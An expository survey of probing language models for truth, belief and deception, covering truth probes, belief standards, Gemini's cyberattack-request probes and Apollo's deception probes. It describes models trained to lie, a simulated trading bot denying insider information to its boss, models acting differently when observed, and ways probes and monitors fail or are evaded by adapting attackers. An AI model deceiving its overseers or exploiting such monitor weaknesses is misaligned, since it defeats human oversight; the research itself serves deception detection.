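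Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations step by step until a nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, so the procedure could tailor each edit to the position. Nanda and colleagues used one fixed direction for each state of each square, and their edits worked about equally well. Their result is better evidence that the board was already represented in the network, because a fixed direction doesn't vary with the position, so the network itself must compute which moves are legal.

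## A case in detail: probing language models for truth and belief

Othello-GPT has separate directions for each square of the board, so it can represent who owns a disc without having any state that stands for truth. A language model could likewise represent that Paris is in France without marking the sentence "Paris is in France" as true. Since 2022, researchers have used probes to investigate whether models do mark sentences this way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes such a mark as an internal tag. The model tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and uses the tag along with other information to produce its output. If a probe could read this tag, researchers could detect when a model writes something it has tagged as false.

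### Labelled statements and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried the most direct approach, which was to train probes to tell true statements from false ones. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion", and the rest false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, and trained the probes on the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, because a probe that had learned only topic-specific patterns would fail on a new topic. The probes had three hidden layers, so they were not linear.

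Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. At the fourth layer from the end, accuracy on the topic left out of training ranged from 73 per cent for animals to 88 per cent for cities. Accuracy was 97 per cent on an extra set about capitals, but that set overlaps heavily with the cities set. They kept the best of ten probes for each topic, which inflates the figures a little, but the probes had clearly found something that different topics share.

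Almost none of the statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann turned sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and tested the probes again. These are the results for scientific facts, in per cent.

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
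| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would be right about a negated sentence exactly when it was wrong about the original, so it would have scored about 18 per cent. The probes scored 37 per cent, which is between the two and more informative than a score of 50 would have been.

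For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. They call the resulting accuracy surprisingly poor. But if they used every statement they had, the negations made up only about 3 per cent of the training set, so the probes could ignore negation with little effect on their training accuracy. The experiment shows that the original probes hadn't found a representation of truth, but it is weaker evidence that no such representation existed.

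Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to fix with more data. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, so they have to leave out "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices", and any disputed claim about economics. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are true and easy to verify online, those that are true and socially acceptable to assert, and those that most Westerners believe. A probe for any of these properties would score well. If some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief might score higher than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true.

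### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to probe for truth without labels. They wanted a method that would still work on questions people can't answer, and on models that had learned to repeat human errors. They looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

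1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and store the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word the text ends with.
4. Train a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that make the following penalty as small as possible.

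penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if the smaller of them is zero. Both terms are necessary because a probe with a constant output can make either one zero. If it always outputs 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. If it always outputs 0, the second term is zero but the first is 1. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

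Moving the probe's two probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the penalty from 0.16 to 0.0001, however confident the model itself is. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probe's probabilities therefore can't be the model's degrees of belief. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the penalty unchanged, so the method can't determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so accuracy could never fall below 50 per cent.

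They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had been trained on most of the test datasets), CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a linear probe trained with labels. CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets.

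Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. They hoped that a model would continue the pattern of wrong answers even if its activations still encoded the right one. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This could mean that UnifiedQA represented one answer as true and wrote another. But according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had much the same effect as wrong ones, so the unfamiliar prompt may just have disrupted the model's answers. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. On activations from the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent.

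Levinstein and Herrmann couldn't get CCS to work on LLaMA 30b. They used plain sentences and their negations. The penalty fell close to zero, but accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 per cent. At the fourth layer from the end, a probe with a hidden layer gave the affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.990 and the negated ones 0.012. It had learned to detect negation, even though step 3 should have prevented that.

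A linear probe can't do the same for every pair, because after step 3 its average score is identical for both kinds of sentence. Yet *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that linear probes also reached penalties of 0.002 to 0.004 with 53 to 56 per cent accuracy. These probes must have sorted at least some pairs by another property.

A probe can avoid the CCS penalty entirely while tracking a property that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose it gives the affirmative sentence a 1 and its negation a 0 if the sentence is about a European company, and the reverse if it is about any other company. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the penalty is zero. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about "true and commonly believed", since its probability and that of its denial also add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues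 argued in 2023 that unsupervised methods like CCS may find some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

This argument applies only partly to linear probes. The European probe has to combine two yes-or-no facts, as in the earlier coin-toss example, and no weighted sum can do that unless the network has already computed the combination. A linear CCS probe is therefore limited in what it can find, but it will tend to find whichever suitable combination stands out most in the activations, which may not be truth. Burns and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. When they dropped the penalty and took the direction in which the paired activations differed most, accuracy was 70.1 per cent, only about a point lower than with CCS. The most prominent difference was related to the correct answer on their datasets but not on Levinstein and Herrmann's.

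### A second direction for negated statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labelled statements but used linear probes. One of these needs almost no training:

w = average activation of true statements − average activation of false statements

Marks and Tegmark found that such difference-in-means probes transferred to new datasets as well as other probes did, and that their directions had more influence on the model's output. Haufe's distinction between decoding and encoding suggests why. Adding an ordinary probe's weights to an activation can also disturb properties unrelated to truth. The difference in means cancels any property that is equally common in true and false statements, so it points along the direction in which the network encodes truth.

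To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark prompted it to label statements such as "Paris is in France" true or false. They then shifted the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" before and after. The shift could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Together with the transfer results, this led them to conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

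Negation was still a problem, because the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different for negated statements. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that a model has several truth features but no unified one.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a tidier explanation. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by two directions. Along one of them, which we can call g, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, p, the sides swap when the statement is negated. Going from a false statement to a true one therefore moves the activation by

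g + p for affirmative statements

g − p for negated statements

Suppose g is (1, 0) and p is (0, 1.2), which are invented numbers. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the weights (1, 1.2). Going from false to true raises its score by 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 on affirmative statements but changes it by 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 on negated ones. The probe will therefore tend to classify true negated statements as false, which would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored below 50 per cent. If 3 per cent of the training statements are negated, the weights become about (1, 1.13), and the score on negated statements still falls by 0.35. If the training set has equal numbers of both kinds, the weights are (1, 0), and the score rises by 1 for both.

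On this account, a balanced training set would have fixed a linear probe, but adding a few negations could hardly have done so. Bürger and colleagues used the two directions to build a classifier, which separated true from false factual statements with 94 per cent accuracy and did about as well on lies in more realistic scenarios. The account also fits the earlier mathematics. Whether "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is true depends on the underlying fact and on the presence of "doesn't", combined in the same way as the two coin tosses. A linear probe can therefore succeed on both affirmative and negated sentences only if the network has already combined the two, and the direction g is evidence that it has.

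### How far truth probes transfer

There is now little doubt that truth probes transfer across topics when the statements are simple and factual. Azaria and Mitchell's design, Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, and Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction all support this. Transfer between affirmative and negated statements depends on training the probe on both.

The 2024 paper has "universal" in its title because Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They didn't show that a single set of probe weights works in all four models, and in general it couldn't, because models differ in how many numbers an activation has and in what each number does. Each model needs its own probe, but a researcher who trains one can expect to find a similar structure.

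Probes transfer much less well to different roles. A language model playing a conspiracy theorist will write things that contradict what it writes elsewhere. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers that three models had given while playing characters with beliefs contrary to fact. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. That is the fair comparison, because if all the false answers come from conspiracy theorists and all the true ones from ordinary prompts, a probe can score well just by detecting conspiracy theorists. Bürger and the other authors call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts, the same remedy that worked for negation, although there are far more roles than ways to negate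 a sentence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question the assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose one with more than two classes. There is a good case for adding classes, because a yes-or-no probe labels every claim true or false, even one about which the model presumably has no opinion, such as the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. That label has a 50% chance of being right and looks the same as the probe's label for the claim about Paris.

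### Four standards for belief

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. Some critics think that no probe could find a belief in a language model, because the model is trained to predict the next word, not to represent what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model "knows" things only in the sense in which an encyclopedia does. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model to predict text, because people wrote much of that text because it was true. This shows only that models might have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that accurate beliefs aren't useful in some conditions.

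To make the question testable, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards.

- Accuracy: the state marks mostly true things as true, on matters where one would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the marks fit together across negations, conjunctions and rewordings.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

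The general truth direction is the best candidate so far. Bürger and colleagues' results are evidence that it can be decoded, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that models use it.

The probe does well on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, since a researcher could deceive a model by training it on falsehoods. They chose truth because it is easier to check and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones do. This standard applies only to questions with known answers, so 94 per cent on simple facts is about as high a score as anyone could ask for. But the probe could still be tracking any other property that coincides with truth on those facts.

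The direction passes the negation test of coherence that earlier probes failed, but negation is only the simplest case. A probe that was 94 per cent accurate on both statements and their negations would contradict itself on at most 12 per cent of the pairs, which is perhaps no worse than people do. Herrmann and Levinstein also want a probe to classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and to classify "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" consistently with its two halves. Longer combinations may need a different layer. Marks and Tegmark found that probes do better at later layers as sentences become more logically complex, presumably because the model has to evaluate the parts first.

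Herrmann and Levinstein took Marks and Tegmark's separate directions for negated statements as weak evidence against uniformity. The two-dimensional account largely removes this evidence, since g works for both affirmative and negated statements and for new topics. The failures with role-play are more serious. The standard as stated only requires a probe to work across subjects, but someone who wants to decode beliefs in a working system also needs it to work across the characters a model plays. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that uniformity depends on the tools available. If researchers learned to predict how the truth direction changes with a model's role, a decoder that adjusted for the change could count as uniform.

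The evidence is weakest on whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark's shift changed whether the model answered "True" or "False", but shifting a state that merely prepares the model to write "True" would have the same effect. Similarly, a state that prepares the model to produce a plural verb can look like a representation of the subject. Changing the answer words would help distinguish these possibilities. Tao and colleagues did this for a different task and found layers that represented the answer independently of the word for it.

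Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding experiment. A model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, the edited representation affects its advice as well as whether it calls the statement true. But advice depends on aims as well as beliefs. A model that aimed to get the person wet would use the same belief to give worse advice. A researcher can predict the effect of editing a representation of grammatical number without knowing the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein think the dependence on aims is why nobody yet has a comprehensive test of whether a model uses a representation as a belief.

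### True, widely believed, asserted, believed

A probe trained on uncontroversial facts can't distinguish between four properties the facts share: they are true, most people believe them, a writer is likely to assert them, and (if models have beliefs) the model believes them. Other statements have only some of these properties.

| Case | True? | Widely believed? | Likely to be asserted? | Believed by the model? |
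|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in ordinary text | yes | yes | yes | presumably |
| "Humans have exactly five senses", in ordinary text | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| "The earth is flat", when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist | no | no | yes | presumably not |
| A fact that the model knows but has learned to deny | yes | usually | no | yes |
| A falsehood that researchers planted in the training data | no | no | yes | yes, if the planting worked |

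Common misconceptions can test whether a probe follows truth or popularity, because they are widely believed but false. If a probe gives a high score to the claim that humans have exactly five senses, it is following what people believe or write, unless the model shares the misconception, in which case the probe may be following the model's belief. The test is therefore informative only if there is other evidence that the model does not share the misconception, such as a correct explanation of the sense of balance when asked. Obscure truths, which few people have any view about, provide a similar test, since a probe that follows truth should give them high scores and a probe that follows popularity should not.

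Role-play separates what a model is likely to assert from both truth and common belief. A model playing a flat-earther, for example, is likely to say that the earth is flat, which almost nobody believes. Von Klinski and colleagues' results suggest that many probes don't reliably track the truth during role-play. The models may still have stable beliefs, since the probes may have learned the wrong direction from data without role-play.

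Planted falsehoods would separate truth from the model's belief. They matter especially for probes trained with labels, which learn to predict the truth and not what the model thinks. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing everything said by an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are very accurate, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. If a model were reliably wrong about some subject, a probe trained on that subject could learn to reverse the model's tag and get nearly everything right. A researcher should therefore train the probe on ordinary facts and then apply it to the planted falsehood. A high score would suggest that the probe tracks the model's belief rather than truth or common belief. The model would probably also assert the falsehood, though, so this test can't separate belief from assertion.

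For that pair, the model has to believe one thing and say another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to do this and checked in their written reasoning that they still held the belief they were denying. A post about the study, also titled *Did you lie?*, reports that most earlier models trained to lie failed this check. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on the new models. So at least part of what those probes detect seems to depend on how the lie is produced, not only on the gap between what a model believes and what it says.

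### Does belief have to show in behaviour?

In each of these cases, the researcher needs to know what the model believes before drawing any firm conclusion from the probe's score. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the probe, and philosophers disagree about how much of it must come from the model's behaviour.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein defend attributing mental states to language models. They argue that models have internal representations according to several theories of representation, and that some of these representations could play the roles of beliefs and desires. They concede that models provide much less behavioural evidence than people do, but think our access to the models' internals makes up for this: "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (quoted in Friedman and Duede 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). According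 to Friedman and Duede, however, Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence on whether models use these representations unclear.

Friedman and Duede, in a draft of May 2026, object to the general method behind this strategy, in which researchers first list the features of belief, then find an internal state that has them and conclude that the model believes something. One problem is that researchers choose the concepts, which can affect the results. The Othello probes gave very different results for "black" and "white" than for "mine" and "yours", and a truth probe might give different results if someone relabelled its data by what experts accept or what seems reasonable.

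Friedman and Duede's main objection is that Herrmann and Levinstein's standards don't pick out belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer planning a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides action, applies to any subject and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of the standards. Belief, unlike acceptance, responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. Telling the two apart therefore requires varying the evidence and the stakes, and Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained on true and false sentences is far too coarse for this.

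The objection is right about existing truth probes, but it also suggests an experiment that uses one. A researcher could ask a model whether a certain mushroom is edible, once for a quiz and once for someone about to cook it, and read the probe's score for "this mushroom is edible" each time. The researcher could then add a botanist's report that the mushroom is poisonous. If the score changes in response to the report but is the same for the quiz and the cook, the probed state behaves like a belief. If the score is lower for the cook even without the report, the state behaves more like acceptance. Designing such data would be hard, as Friedman and Duede say, but their argument does not rule it out.

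Friedman and Duede want the study of behaviour to come first so that researchers know what to look for inside the model. They follow a 2017 article in which Krakauer and colleagues make the same complaint about neuroscience. One of its examples is research on fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had applied electrical signals to the whole fish and worked out in detail how it avoids interference from its neighbours. They had to watch fish catching prey to realise that prey produce a much more local signal. When they applied signals of that kind, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would never have revealed. Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training, its prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it has to work with.

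Language models also now offer more behaviour to study than Herrmann and Levinstein described in 2024, when they wrote that models don't plan over long periods and only produce probabilities for words. Friedman and Duede describe systems that search the web, write code and send emails. What such a system does with a claim is better evidence of belief than whether it labels the claim "True".

But behaviour can't replace internal evidence for detecting deception, which is why people wanted truth probes. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' accounts of their own workings are often misleading, and that a model may act differently when it detects an observer. A model that deceives consistently would behave, under observation, like one that believes what it says. The natural compromise is to calibrate a probe where behaviour reveals what the model believes, then rely on the probe where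 behaviour might mislead. Cooney's results suggest that this step may fail, because the probes worked when a prompt told the model to lie but lost much of their accuracy when training had taught it to lie.

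## Probes as detectors in new conditions and in working systems

A company that wants a warning when its language model lies, or when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, needs a probe that catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. It doesn't need to settle whether the model has beliefs. The probe may even work by detecting something that merely accompanies lying, as long as the two still occur together in the conditions where the company uses the probe.

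Two rates describe how well a detector does:

true positive rate = harmful cases flagged / all harmful cases

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases

The probe gives each case a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

The chance that a probe's alarm is correct depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on the probe's detection and false positive rates. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Overall accuracy is a misleading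 measure here, because this probe classifies about 99.0 per cent of requests correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

Many studies report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. Suppose probe A scores 95 per cent of harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 5 per cent below every harmless case, while probe B scores all harmful cases below the top 5 per cent of harmless cases and above the remaining harmless cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, A catches 95 per cent of harmful cases and B catches none.

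### Cyberattack requests sent to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe gives every token of a request a linear score and averages the scores. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the request.

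Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and a set of harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The researchers counted samples of ordinary traffic as harmless. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. To make long attacks, they inserted a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of computer code. They also had another model disguise attacks as stories. The table gives error rates as percentages.

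| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, short security questions | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 16.78 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 14.15 |
| Nonlinear probe chosen by the researchers | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
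| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the request | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because a harmful request of 20 tokens among 900,000 contributes only one part in 45,000 to the average. Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this, but a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would be flagged 59 per cent of the time. One probe that used the highest scores flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

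The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. It generalised to long prompts without being trained on them, but it is not linear. Training a different nonlinear probe directly on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

The false alarms on security questions suggest that the probes partly detect the topic. The averaging probe flagged these questions about eleven times as often as ordinary requests. But Gemini itself flagged even more of them, so harmless and harmful questions may simply be hard to tell apart. A student can ask the same question about a vulnerability as a criminal who means to exploit it.

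Even the chosen probe would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one in 1,000 short requests were an attack, its error rates imply that about 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend letting the probe decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8 per cent of cases gave a lower overall error than either the probe or the language model alone, although these estimates are very uncertain. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer with other priorities might prefer another combination.

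Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied this arrangement in a 2025 report, which is also the source of the moving-average probe in the table. According to Kramár and colleagues, the report found that a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini available to users. But the error rates come from test sets, and users who know about a detector will look for ways around it. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Training a model against a probe can also change the probe's reliability.

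### Apollo's deception probes

An expert can usually judge from the text whether a request is harmful, for example because it asks for help with a cyberattack, but labelling deception requires a judgement about what the model is trying to do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained probes to detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt three of these probes for their study of role-play, and their account shows how much the training data differed from probe to probe.

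Apollo's researchers trained one probe on true scientific facts, placing each fact after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, so that the label depended only on the instruction. They trained another on short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They built a third from the difference between the model's activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to one question, "Are you being deceptive?" They chose the sign of this difference by experiment, and the sign that worked better was the opposite of what the words suggest.

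Von Klinski and colleagues tested the probes on Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows each probe's AUROC, which is how often it scored a true answer as more honest than a false one.

| Probe | True answers from the usual assistant, false ones from a character | Both answers placed after the character's instructions | True answer breaks a formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
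| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's instruction-based probe did worse than guessing when the character's instructions accompanied both true and false answers, and so no longer indicated which were false. The formatting test, which asks, for example, for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)" with "[11]", suggests why. Most of the probes rated the wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest. Apollo's training data would encourage this mistake, since stating a true fact obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest. A probe could therefore get every training label right by detecting obedience.

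Apollo's researchers could reply that they wanted to detect attempts to mislead, whereas these tests count any answer that contradicts the assistant's usual view as a lie. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request may not be trying to mislead anyone, so this is a fair defence of some of the low scores in the role-play tests. It would also explain a score near 0.5 on the formatting test, where neither answer is an attempt to mislead. But it doesn't explain the actual score of 0.17, which means the probe was responding consistently to the wrong thing.

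The new probe's perfect score on the formatting test isn't surprising, because its training data included questions where the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so the true answer disobeyed the instructions. Its score with the characters is better evidence, since its training data had no characters. But removing the known shortcuts may not be enough. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and on two similar tests for other shortcuts, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions, so something other than those shortcuts must have caused the low score.

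### Who decides what counts as deception?

Better training data won't help if the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs fits this definition, because the player is trying to make the opponent believe something false. A stick insect doesn't, because it misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may not fit either, since it may have learned that whining works without any idea of what its owner believes.

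A language model's behaviour may depend on what it thinks its audience believes, as the poker player's does, or it may not, like the dog's. To find out which, Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model has reason to think its audience believes and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Most datasets label transcripts one at a time, but a single transcript can't show which kind of behaviour it contains.

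Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model itself is trying to deceive anyone in one of the settings that Apollo used to test its probes. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an inside tip and may break company policy by trading on it. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. If the model denies it, the character has lied to the boss, but the model may be writing its part in a story, with no intention of misleading the person who set up the scenario.

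In another case, users in an early version of a dataset said they would build a biological weapon if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and the model was instructed to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately. A program that checks only the letter would label this as deception, though the model had openly refused to help.

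The context can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. If the instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was false but honest. A probe would have been right not to flag it, even though the test would count this as a miss.

Doubtful labels can distort a probe's measured error rates. Suppose that 20 of 100 transcripts labelled deceptive are play-acting. A probe that detected strategic deception perfectly would flag only the other 80, so its measured true positive rate would be 80 per cent. A probe that reacted to dramatic dialogue might score 100 per cent and be chosen instead, even though it is the worse detector.

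Statements that the model itself believes to be false are a narrower target and easier to label. Liars' Bench, a collection of transcripts, uses this target. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the collection to test whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects others. In one of the other kinds, the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful aims. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In a third, it contradicts its established description of itself. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the model's standing instructions, so it can't simply detect an instruction to lie.

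According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), standard detectors often fail to generalize from one kind of lie in the collection to another, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. A probe would be most useful in those cases, since a human reader could catch the other lies.

### Would interpretable features help?

Ordinary probes are prone to shortcuts because they can combine hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a solution because they produce short lists of features. A probe that uses only a few features, each with a description, should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns, and a researcher could inspect those features.

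Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The labels came with the datasets and ranged from the subject of a headline to whether a text's author was human. They compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with five standard methods, including linear probes on the raw activations. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. This prevents a new method from looking good merely because someone tried many versions and reported the luckiest.

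Adding the sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. They didn't help on average when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data or made one class rare, and with randomly altered labels they did no better than a plain linear probe. An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues could also produce one by letting their sparse autoencoder probe use the whole text while the ordinary probes used only the last token. The sparse autoencoder probe then won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent when both used the last token. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could use the whole text as well, so much of the apparent advantage had come from the unfair comparison.

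The feature probes also tended to do worse than linear probes on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance through translation or altered names. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", fit the training data but was too broad beyond it.

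Sparse autoencoder features helped the researchers notice a shortcut. A feature that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often in a space. But the researchers could have found this without a sparse autoencoder, because an ordinary linear probe also gave its highest scores to punctuation when run on a large collection of other text.

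A probe can also take a shortcut by detecting something already available from the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how large a model's error would be on the next token. The text itself supplies the right answer, so the labels need no human judgement. But a model's confidence in its top prediction is already a fairly good guide to its errors. Across 14 models, the correlation between the probe's score and the size of the error fell by 60 per cent on average after Carmichael controlled for this confidence and for the overall size of the activation. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.51 to 0.29.

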